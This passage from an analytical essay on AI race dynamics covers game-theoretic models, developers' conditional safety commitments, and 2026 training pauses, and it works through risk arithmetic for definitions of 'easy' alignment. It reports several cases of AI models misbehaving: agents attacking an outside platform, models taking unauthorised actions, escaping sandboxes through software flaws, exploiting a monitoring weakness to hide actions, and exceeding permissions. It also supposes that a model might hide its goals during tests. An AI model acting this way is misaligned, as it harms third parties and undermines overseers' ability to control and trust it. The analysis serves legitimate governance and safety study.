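If the rival holds back, holding back is at least as good as rushing when 0.45 + 0.45*v* is at least 0.5, which means *v* is at least 1/9. Both countries holding back is then an equilibrium too, and above 1/9 the game is a Stag Hunt. Below 1/9, rushing is better whatever the rival does. If *v* is also at least 0, both countries would still be better off if both held back than if both rushed, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

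Even when mutual restraint is an equilibrium, holding back is worthwhile for a country only if it is confident enough that its rival will do the same. The last column below shows the minimum probability it must assign to that.

| *v* | Both hold back | Only this country rushes | Only the rival rushes | Both rush | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 | Never enough |
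| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 11% |

At *v* = 0.5, if two countries each think the other is 60% likely to hold back, both hold back, and the risk of extinction is 10%. If each thinks the other is only 30% likely to hold back, both rush, and the risk is 55% by either country's estimates. Carlsmith warns that such expectations can be self-fulfilling, because a country that announces its rival is bound to rush gives that rival a reason to rush.

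### More danger can make restraint easier

Suppose better methods reduce the risk from rushing to 20% for a country's own AI and 30% for its rival's, while mutual restraint still leaves a 10% risk. At *v* = 0.5, rushing alone is now worth 0.8, compared with 0.68 for mutual restraint. Each country does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and the risk is 25%. That is much lower than the 55% they faced when both rushed before, but higher than the 10% they could have had by trusting each other.

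Other models have the same feature. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma when the chance of catastrophe is low and as a Stag Hunt when it is higher. The game changes at a 10% chance of catastrophe if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 50% if it is only as bad as winning is good. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, whereas the threshold in our example depends on *v*. They differ because a pause in the post's model leaves everyone where they are, while restraint in our example still leads to a new world order in which the rival has a share. So how much the countries need to trust each other's intentions depends partly on whether an agreement would prevent superintelligence or only delay it.

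Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that may be unequally capable. Each either pauses or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause. If they worry about it less, both may race, especially when they are almost level. Between these extremes, the game can be a Stag Hunt, or the leader can pause because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Our symmetrical table cannot show this last case. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

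*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety advances at a fixed rate. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. When the danger is intermediate, racing is still an equilibrium, but so is pacing, in which the leader waits for safety to catch up. When the danger is high, only pacing is an equilibrium.

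Suppose that profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race, and by 10% a year if both keep pace with safety, which advances half as fast as the firms can. If racing brings disaster at a constant rate, both firms prefer to slow down together once that rate exceeds 10% a year. Both may still race, because a firm that slows down alone loses profit to its rival. Faster safety progress makes a joint slowdown easier to sustain. But if the danger rises in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability and the delay tax is therefore very small.

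Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes pacing harder. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but the two models differ in timing. Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, so they can use information only to judge how much they need to risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can see its rival speed up can respond at once, which makes cheating less attractive. Jensen and colleagues cite another model in which publishing capabilities reduces the risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win. Real developers can watch and respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide where monitoring works.

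### What stays the same when the outcome changes

In the two-country example, the technical risks of 50%, 60% and 10% are the same in every row of the table, but the outcome changes with *v*, which is a preference, and with what each country expects the other to do. Armstrong's formulas give a similar result. With µ = 1, the chance of disaster ranges from zero to 83%, although full safety always requires the same sacrifice.

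In Carlsmith's terms, trust that lowers the risk from 55% to 10% improves civilization's competence but doesn't change the problem profile. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say risk depends "not only on technical considerations", which fits either a technical or a sociotechnical definition of difficulty.

However, both probabilities depend on countries' choices as well as technical facts. The 50% depends on how much safety work a country does when it rushes, and the 10% depends on how long both countries hold back and what they do with the time. An expert who gives a 50% chance of catastrophe may already have assumed a race, in which case we can infer little from that figure about what would happen without one.

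### What the models assume and how to test them

Most of these models treat each firm or country as a single decision-maker that knows the risks and consistently pursues its own interests. Carlsmith notes that real decision-makers may have false beliefs. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush no matter what its rival does and see no point in an agreement, so the game is neither a Stag Hunt nor a Prisoner's Dilemma. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people may race even though going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". If so, the fact that developers are racing doesn't show that they gain by it.

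Some models also treat things that developers can change as fixed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges that its race has only two identical players, who learn about safety at a rate they can't affect. Fudenberg and Koh also treat the speed of safety progress as fixed, so neither firm can increase it by spending more on research.

Experiments can test how people respond to a race, though not yet how AI companies do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a game in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. The player who was ahead at the end won a large prize but risked losing everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of unsafe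 choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The results supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Later analysis found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Among people who had just played safe and were level with their opponent, the odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the opponent had chosen it. This fits the race models' assumption that people care about what their rivals do.

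The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In the full analysis, the effect of position after a safe round was barely significant when the researchers controlled for first-round choices, and not significant when they didn't. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that having one makes people act less safely. The risk also fell only on the person who took it, whereas a disaster in most of the models harms everyone.

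A better experiment would give only some participants a rival, and would let one player's failure wipe out both players' earnings. It could also vary whether players see each other's progress, to test the disagreement about information. Records from real developers would be even more informative. If the models are right, firms with longer leads should spend longer on safety before release, and should cut that time when a rival catches up. To test risk compensation, researchers would need to know what a firm planned to build before it had a cheaper safety method and what it built afterwards. These records would have to predate the decisions, because a firm that has already cut a test can easily say the test was unnecessary.

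## Do developers pay the tax when rivals may not?

In 2026 the leading AI companies stopped some of their training, held back finished models and postponed a new one. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they lost ground to competitors as a result. But most of the delays lasted only weeks, and both companies had policies that allowed them to do less on safety if their rivals did.

### Promises that depend on rivals

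OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its policy for managing the most serious risks from its models. When OpenAI revised the policy in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

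The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once one company has released a dangerous system, a second may add little to the danger. Several developers could therefore each meet the condition while their standards fell together. The clause is probably still in force. OpenAI later wrote, in a separate document on its legal duties, that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, although this does not confirm that every clause still applies.

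Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In the original version, quoted by PC Gamer, the company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. According to Semafor, one executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

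GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the new policy did not lower any safeguard already in place. But Anthropic now presents some expensive measures, such as a demanding standard of protection against theft, as recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that adopting them alone might make it fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. It also promises to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and it can adopt them at a similar cost. So a rival's example can excuse lower standards at Anthropic, but it can also raise them, though only where the extra cost is small. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

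People disagree about how firm the old promise was. One view in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the commitment was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many observers now expected the company to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

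### Delays in 2026

The pauses that summer followed accidents. In July, without being asked to, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 18 August Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI had responded by pausing training for two weeks and adding security controls. The pause covered reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) states that the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety.

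Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that OpenAI took the new precautions partly because it thought its next model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks. A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down.

Anthropic had also paused some work. In July it had disclosed three incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company then stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also stopped training these models in the riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed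 by the time it disclosed the pause. Both companies paused at roughly the same time, but each was reacting to its own accidents. Fortune (2026) quotes a popular AI commentator who welcomed the pauses but hoped that next time companies would act "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

OpenAI began a wider pause in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed research environments. Some reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws, which the company then fixed.

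In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says that this pause came "at a real competitive cost" and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about two days after the pause began. But OpenAI's own launches continued. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the companies' safety campaign, OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes after Anthropic's release.

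Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was permitted to do. Rivals continued to release models that autumn. Anthropic released two on 9 November, one of them only to vetted organisations, and Google released four between mid-October and 18 November.

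Later that month, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said no accident had prompted the delay. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, is quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) as explaining that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

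Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. It still accepts that the company postponed something, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. One commenter on the LessWrong post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for part of the lost time.

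The longest delay came before all of these. From February to June, Anthropic held back Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. If so, Anthropic burned part of its lead, in Carlsmith's sense.

### Appeals to slow down together

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines. Schulman wanted companies to start designing arrangements for a slowdown themselves before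 the government got involved.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate worldwide. The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to take without waiting for others. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for alignment work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

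*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Any of them could in theory have slowed down at any time, as Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, but competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump hindered a joint slowdown. The Information also expected OpenAI to have difficulty getting every leading developer to agree on how to slow down (*OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*).

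By the end of November, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asking for legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed five principles for it, including a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic already waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. He is therefore willing to accept a wait more than four times as long if rivals have to accept it too. This difference is the closest thing in the record to a measure of how competitive pressure affects one company. But Anthropic has carried out only the 14-day wait, and proposing a longer one requires little of the company while Congress has not acted.

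A company that believes it is safer than its rivals has the same reason not to stop alone as a country in Carlsmith's two-country example. A commenter on the LessWrong post supposed that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and only 60% if someone else does. But every developer can believe it is safer than its rivals.

Companies can also have selfish reasons to ask for common rules. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could afford rules that would shut out smaller ones. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, quotes his point that the rules impose fixed costs which big laboratories can absorb. A company's appeal for regulation is therefore weaker evidence of its motives than a decision to give up a release.

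Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected the idea that companies need to slow down together. According to Freedom Bunker, he told the laboratories to police themselves without a cartel or anyone's permission. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Meta had itself delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, a developer can bear the tax alone if it cares enough, and calls for coordination are partly an excuse. Trump dismissed the campaign for a different reason, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that believes this is unlikely to make its own companies wait.

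### Which rules bind developers

No law yet makes all developers observe a common waiting period like the one Amodei wants. OpenAI names two sets of requirements that it prepares for, and neither includes one. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act mainly requires large developers to disclose how they manage risks and to report serious incidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act.

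The accord the leading laboratories signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary. It encourages them to police themselves, and Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. Two months later, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement. Even the law Amodei wants would bind only American companies, and he writes that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

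### Whether this counts as paying

Developers with close rivals have slowed down alone, contrary to the simplest prediction of the race models. OpenAI stopped its most important training for 11 days with Anthropic close behind, and Huamani and Chan report that it also put off going public while it continued its safety work. Anthropic gave up about four months with Mythos and at least six weeks with its next model, which would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

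Companies can also push each other towards more caution. Amodei says that when recruits turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become more interested in the practice. Anthropic followed OpenAI in asking METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, to review its accidents. However, OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's halt to riskier training all came after something had gone wrong, and Anthropic's six-week delay came after a summer of such incidents.

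Anthropic's timing may also have depended on its rivals. The commenter who gave the 80% and 60% figures suggested that Anthropic could slow down more comfortably because OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time that autumn and Chinese companies seemed to be falling behind. The claim about Chinese companies is doubtful, since Freedom Bunker reports that a Chinese model published on 4 November came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not pace the frontier alone. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

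The delays are also short compared with what people think alignment needs. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is about 12% of one year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is much longer than America's lead over China, so he expects it to require an international agreement. Nobody has tested whether a company would accept a delay that long.

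Nor did all of this time go towards alignment.

| Delay | Length | Main problem | Is it an alignment tax? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's release of Mythos | About 4 months | Hackers could misuse the model | Mostly not, because a model that helps a hacker does what its user intends |
| OpenAI's August pause | 2 weeks | Agents attacked outside targets, and Astra might be dangerous | Partly |
| Anthropic's riskier training | Several weeks | Models took unauthorised actions | Mostly |
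| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | A model got out of its closed environment | Partly, since the company mainly strengthened the barriers |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | The model exceeded its permissions | Yes |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | At least 6 weeks | Theft of weights, and the quality of alignment | Partly, in unknown proportions |

The September pause illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have finished their alignment training, so the company needs strong barriers around them, which contain a misaligned model but do not align it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, in a separate review, METR and another group, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One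 would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

A company that cared nothing about alignment would still have had reasons for most of these delays. If a competitor steals a model's weights, the developer loses the lead it spent billions to build. Legal risk is another reason. Anthropic says in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* adds that the company warned of regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation. OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might complain or sue.

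These motives are useful because a real delay can reduce risk whatever the reason for it. But they work best when outsiders can see the failure or find out about it later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but insufficient on its own, and Amodei wants regulation as well. If a model behaved well in every test while concealing its own goals, there would be no victim who could sue and no bad publicity until it acted. The developer would have to accept months of delay for a danger that its customers could not see and its rivals might ignore. OpenAI came closest to this when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, before the public had the model. But those tests revealed the fault, and OpenAI had just had two public accidents.

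## What does an "easy world" hold fixed under each definition?

Forecasters often assume that alignment is easy, or that it is hard, and then ask how likely a catastrophe is and which plans would help. An easy world is a scenario that assumes alignment is easy. If "easy" means only that a method exists, the scenario leaves open whether developers would accept delays like those of 2026. If it means that developers will use the method, the scenario already assumes they would accept such delays.

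### Published scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the range from very easy to impossible into three scenarios.

| Scenario | What Anthropic assumes | What it leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques, such as human feedback and constitutional AI, are already largely sufficient, and safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Whether every important developer applies these techniques carefully enough |
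| Intermediate | A catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but enough focused scientific and engineering work can prevent it | How long the work takes, how much performance it costs, and whether rivals wait |
| Pessimistic | People cannot control systems that are broadly more capable than they are, so nobody should build them | Whether everyone would refrain |

The optimistic scenario combines a technical claim, that existing techniques are sufficient, with a prediction that catastrophe is unlikely. The prediction holds only if developers use those techniques. It may be fair to assume they will use human feedback, since it also makes products better. But elsewhere in the essay Anthropic warns that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems, and it doesn't say whether the optimistic scenario includes such a race.

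In the intermediate scenario, the outcome depends almost entirely on what counts as "enough" work. A developer can finish two years of work with a three-year lead but not with a three-month one, and both cases count as intermediate. Anthropic mentions halting AI progress only for scenarios at or near the pessimistic end, but a pause could matter just as much to the developer with the three-month lead.

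*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) describes a range of views that explicitly include cost. On the easy view, developers can reliably prevent catastrophic risks for about 1–10% of the cost of developing the system. On the medium view, the figure is perhaps 10–100%, measured in money, time or whatever fits best. For a $10 billion system, the boundary between the two views is $1 billion. This fixes the size of the tax but not who would bear it, and Dafoe notes that people also differ on how rational regulation will be.

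Other measures include competition through its effect on the pace of development. *Understanding how hard alignment is* uses a ratio. The numerator is the number of years humanity would need to build aligned AGI if nobody built AGI until they were more than 95% confident it was safe. The denominator is the number of years until AGI in the world as it is today. Suppose these are 20 and 10 years, so the ratio is 2. If a treaty then slowed AI so that AGI was 20 years away, the ratio would fall to 1, although aligned AGI would still take 20 years. The ratio is a sensible guide to whether alignment research will be ready in time, but a world may count as "easy" just because AI is advancing slowly.

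*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* measures labour instead. It puts the work of making steam engines safe at about 15,000–30,000 person-years, and all rocketry up to the end of the Apollo Moon programme at 3.3–3.7 million. Alignment and safety research has taken between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years so far, with a middle estimate of 10,000. The author guesses that the work is 10–20% done, which would put the total at 50,000–100,000 person-years, making alignment harder than steam engines but far easier than Apollo. Most of the underlying figures are rough estimates that the author got from AI models, so they show little more than orders of magnitude.

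An estimate in person-years doesn't determine when the work will be finished. If 40,000 person-years of work remained, 2,000 researchers would need 20 years and 20,000 would need two, provided they could divide the work that finely. The author treats the finish date as a separate question and thinks the field will very likely not finish in time.

The comparison with steam engines and Apollo comes from Chris Olah's informal scale, which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, uses in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger writes that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, alignment is no harder than the steam engine, and he does not expect us to fail. That prediction depends on what people do as well as on how hard the problem is, and *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes "obvious ways" to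 fail in the same easy world. Hubinger also warns that for harder problems, a race might leave too little time for AI systems to finish the alignment research.

### Adding up the risk

Carlsmith's problem and competence profiles make it possible to separate these judgements. In words, Carlsmith gives the overall chance of failure as the chance of each problem profile multiplied by the chance of failing on that profile, added up over all the profiles:

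P(failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(failure | profile).

Competition and the possibility of stopping both enter through the second factor. Carlsmith counts it as "victory" if people keep control of AI and get the main benefits of superintelligence, and as "costly non-failure" if they keep control but give up some of those benefits. People can therefore avoid failure without an alignment method, as long as they do not build the systems that need one.

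This example uses invented numbers. There is a 50% chance that a method with a low alignment tax exists, a 30% chance that the only method has a high tax, and a 20% chance that no method exists. Competition is independent of these technical states, with a 30% chance of being weak and a 70% chance of being strong.

| Technical state | Failure if competition is weak (30%) | Failure if competition is strong (70%) | Failure overall |
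|---|---|---|---|
| Low tax (50%) | 2% | 10% | 7.6% |
| High tax (30%) | 15% | 70% | 53.5% |
| No method (20%) | 60% | 95% | 84.5% |

The last column averages over competition. For a high tax, it is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 70% = 53.5%. Applying Carlsmith's formula to that column gives the total risk:

0.5 × 7.6% + 0.3 × 53.5% + 0.2 × 84.5% = 36.75%.

Strong competition raises the chance of failure most when the tax is high, because developers then have the most to gain by skipping alignment. The increase is 55 percentage points, compared with 8 when the tax is low and 35 when there is no method. The order is different in relative terms, since strong competition makes failure five times as likely when the tax is low but only about 1.6 times as likely when there is no method. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* also makes a relative comparison when it calls a competitive race to the bottom most concerning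 in easier scenarios because misaligned systems are less likely to cause a catastrophe there. A planner needs the absolute figures to know where an agreement would prevent the most failures.

The example also assumes a standard for what counts as a method. Yudkowsky's standard in *AGI Ruin* is very low. He would accept a powerful AGI that did one decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks almost all the difficulty is in getting below near-certain extinction, and that reducing the chance to 5% would take only slightly more effort. If he is right, a stricter standard would hardly change the 20% chance of no method, but that chance could change a lot if safety takes steadily more effort as the standard rises.

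### Three easy worlds from the same numbers

Suppose three forecasters accept every number in this example but use "easy" differently. The first means that an alignment method exists, the second that a method with a low alignment tax exists, and the third that a method exists and developers will use it despite its tax. We assume developers will use a method unless its tax is high and competition is strong.

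| Meaning of "easy" | Probability of "easy" | Failure if "easy" | Failure if not "easy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method exists | 80% | 24.8% | 84.5% |
| A low-tax method exists | 50% | 7.6% | 65.9% |
| A method exists and developers will pay its tax | 59% | 8.7% | 77.1% |

The 59% is the 50% chance of a low tax plus the 9% chance of a high tax with weak competition (0.3 × 0.3). Each row gives the same total risk of 36.75%, so the forecasters agree about how dangerous AI is but disagree about how much of that risk is in easy worlds. The share is 54% if "easy" means that a method exists, but only about 10% if it means a low tax.

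Combining figures from different rows can give the wrong total risk. Suppose one forecaster says alignment has an 80% chance of being easy, and another says easy worlds fail 7.6% of the time. With an 84.5% chance of failure in the remaining worlds, a reader would calculate a total risk of 0.8 × 7.6% + 0.2 × 84.5%, or about 23%. This is nearly 14 points too low, because it treats every high-tax world as if the tax were low.

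### A treaty and a cheaper method

Now suppose a treaty guarantees that competition is weak. Alternatively, suppose researchers turn every high-tax method into a low-tax one, so the chance of a low tax rises from 50% to 80%.

| | No change | Treaty | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 36.75% | 17.5% | 23.0% |
| Probability that a method exists | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Probability of a low-tax method | 50% | 50% | 80% |
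| Probability of a method whose tax developers will pay | 59% | 80% | 80% |

The treaty more than halves the risk without changing the chance that a method exists or that its tax is low. A forecaster who defines difficulty by either of those chances would report that alignment is exactly as hard as before, though the world is much safer. If the definition also includes whether developers accept the tax, the treaty and the lower-tax method make alignment easier by exactly the same amount.

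The states in this example describe the methods that developers will have when they need them, so a method with a lower alignment tax changes the state but not Carlsmith's problem profile. Both descriptions give the same total risk if the forecaster uses one consistently.

A real treaty would be less certain to weaken competition. If it raised the chance of weak competition only from 30% to 50%, the total risk would fall to 31.25%. The effects of the two measures also overlap, because both help most when the tax is high and competition is strong. The treaty alone removes 19.25 percentage points of risk and the lower-tax method alone removes about 13.8, but together they remove 23.15, less than their sum of about 33. With the treaty in place, the lower-tax method removes only 3.9 points. A funder therefore cannot judge the value of lower-tax methods from the technical states alone.

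The definition also affects how useful a plan looks to someone who considers only easy worlds. The next table shows how often the worlds that counted as easy before any change would fail afterwards.

| Meaning of "easy" | Failure now | With the treaty | With the cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method exists | 24.8% | 6.9% | 7.6% |
| A low-tax method exists | 7.6% | 2.0% | 7.6% |
| A method exists and developers will pay its tax | 8.7% | 4.0% | 6.7% |

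Whether the treaty is worth negotiating if alignment turns out to be easy depends on what "easy" means. The treaty would prevent failure in about 18% of easy worlds if "easy" means that a method exists, but in under 5% if it means that developers will accept the alignment tax. The second figure is small mainly because that definition excludes the worlds where the treaty would help most. Similarly, methods that reduce the tax look worthless if "easy" means that the tax is already low.

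Under every definition, planning only for easy worlds also neglects the worlds with no method. These make up a fifth of the possibilities but 46% of the risk, and a plan that relies on a method doesn't help in them. Carlsmith is disturbed that many approaches seem to imply "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die". He recommends whatever improves civilization's competence most in expectation, which means judging a plan by its effect on the total risk over all the profiles. He doesn't conclude that every plan must work in the worst case, since guaranteeing safety even if anyone could turn an old phone into a misaligned superintelligence might require very coercive global government.

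### Counting competition twice

If "easy" requires that developers will pay the tax, alignment in this example has a 41% chance of being hard. Suppose a forecaster takes this for a purely technical figure, assumes that a catastrophe requires both hard alignment and a race, and multiplies:

0.41 × 0.7 = 28.7%.

The true chance of strong competition together with a high tax or no method is 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 35%. The 41% already excluded high-tax worlds with weak competition, and the forecaster then discounted for weak competition again. If alignment is hard in this sense, the chance of strong competition is 35/41, or about 85%, so the forecaster should have multiplied 0.41 by 0.85 instead of 0.7.

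Counting competition twice can also make a forecast too pessimistic. The chance that a method exists is 80%, and the chance that one exists and developers will use it despite its alignment tax is 59%. The chance that developers will use a method if it exists is therefore 59/80, or about 74%. Someone who mistakes the 59% for the chance that a method exists may multiply it by 74% and get 44%, which is 15 points too low.

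The remedy is to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith did this in an earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where incentives to build powerful AI agents and the difficulty of aligning them are separate premises. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses the same argument but treats the premises as unconditional, and notes that Carlsmith makes each one conditional on those before it. The difficulty premise is that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still "superficially attractive to deploy". That premise therefore already includes part of what attracts developers. A forecaster who accepts it should next ask how often developers would deploy such systems, given that the systems look attractive.

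Difficulty estimates can include competition in less obvious ways. Carlsmith's report divides the practical challenge into two tasks. Designers have to build a system that does not seek power in unintended ways on some set of inputs, and they and other decision-makers have to restrict the system to those inputs. Suppose a company's system is safe when it works on the company's own documents but not when it reads the open internet. Keeping it off the internet is easy but loses sales if a rival's system has access. An expert who rates this challenge as hard may be thinking of how hard it is to train a safe system, or of the lost sales. Multiplying the expert's estimate by the chance of a race is correct only if the expert meant the training, because an estimate based on lost sales already includes competition.

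The same question applies to Hubinger's estimates. Early in 2024 he gave a 20–25% chance of catastrophe from training AI systems on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. He says developers have a reason to do this training because it is worth a lot of money. The range does not show whether he already allowed for the chance that they will do it or assumed that they will. A forecaster should multiply the estimate by that chance only if he assumed it. Experts who give such figures could remove the doubt by saying how much of this training, and how much safety work, they assume.

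### When difficulty and competition are related

The chance of strong competition may depend on the technical state, although so far it has been the same in every state. In the race models, more danger can make restraint more attractive, so competition might be weaker where the tax is high or no method exists. But intense competition may leave researchers too little time to find a low-tax method, so strong competition and high taxes might occur together. The following table keeps the overall chance of strong competition at 70% and changes only how that chance varies between states.

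| | Strong competition if the tax is low | Strong competition if the tax is high or there is no method | Total risk | Method exists and developers will pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger encourages restraint | 90% | 50% | 32.85% | 65% |
| No relation | 70% | 70% | 36.75% | 59% |
| Competition goes with danger | 50% | 90% | 40.65% | 53% |

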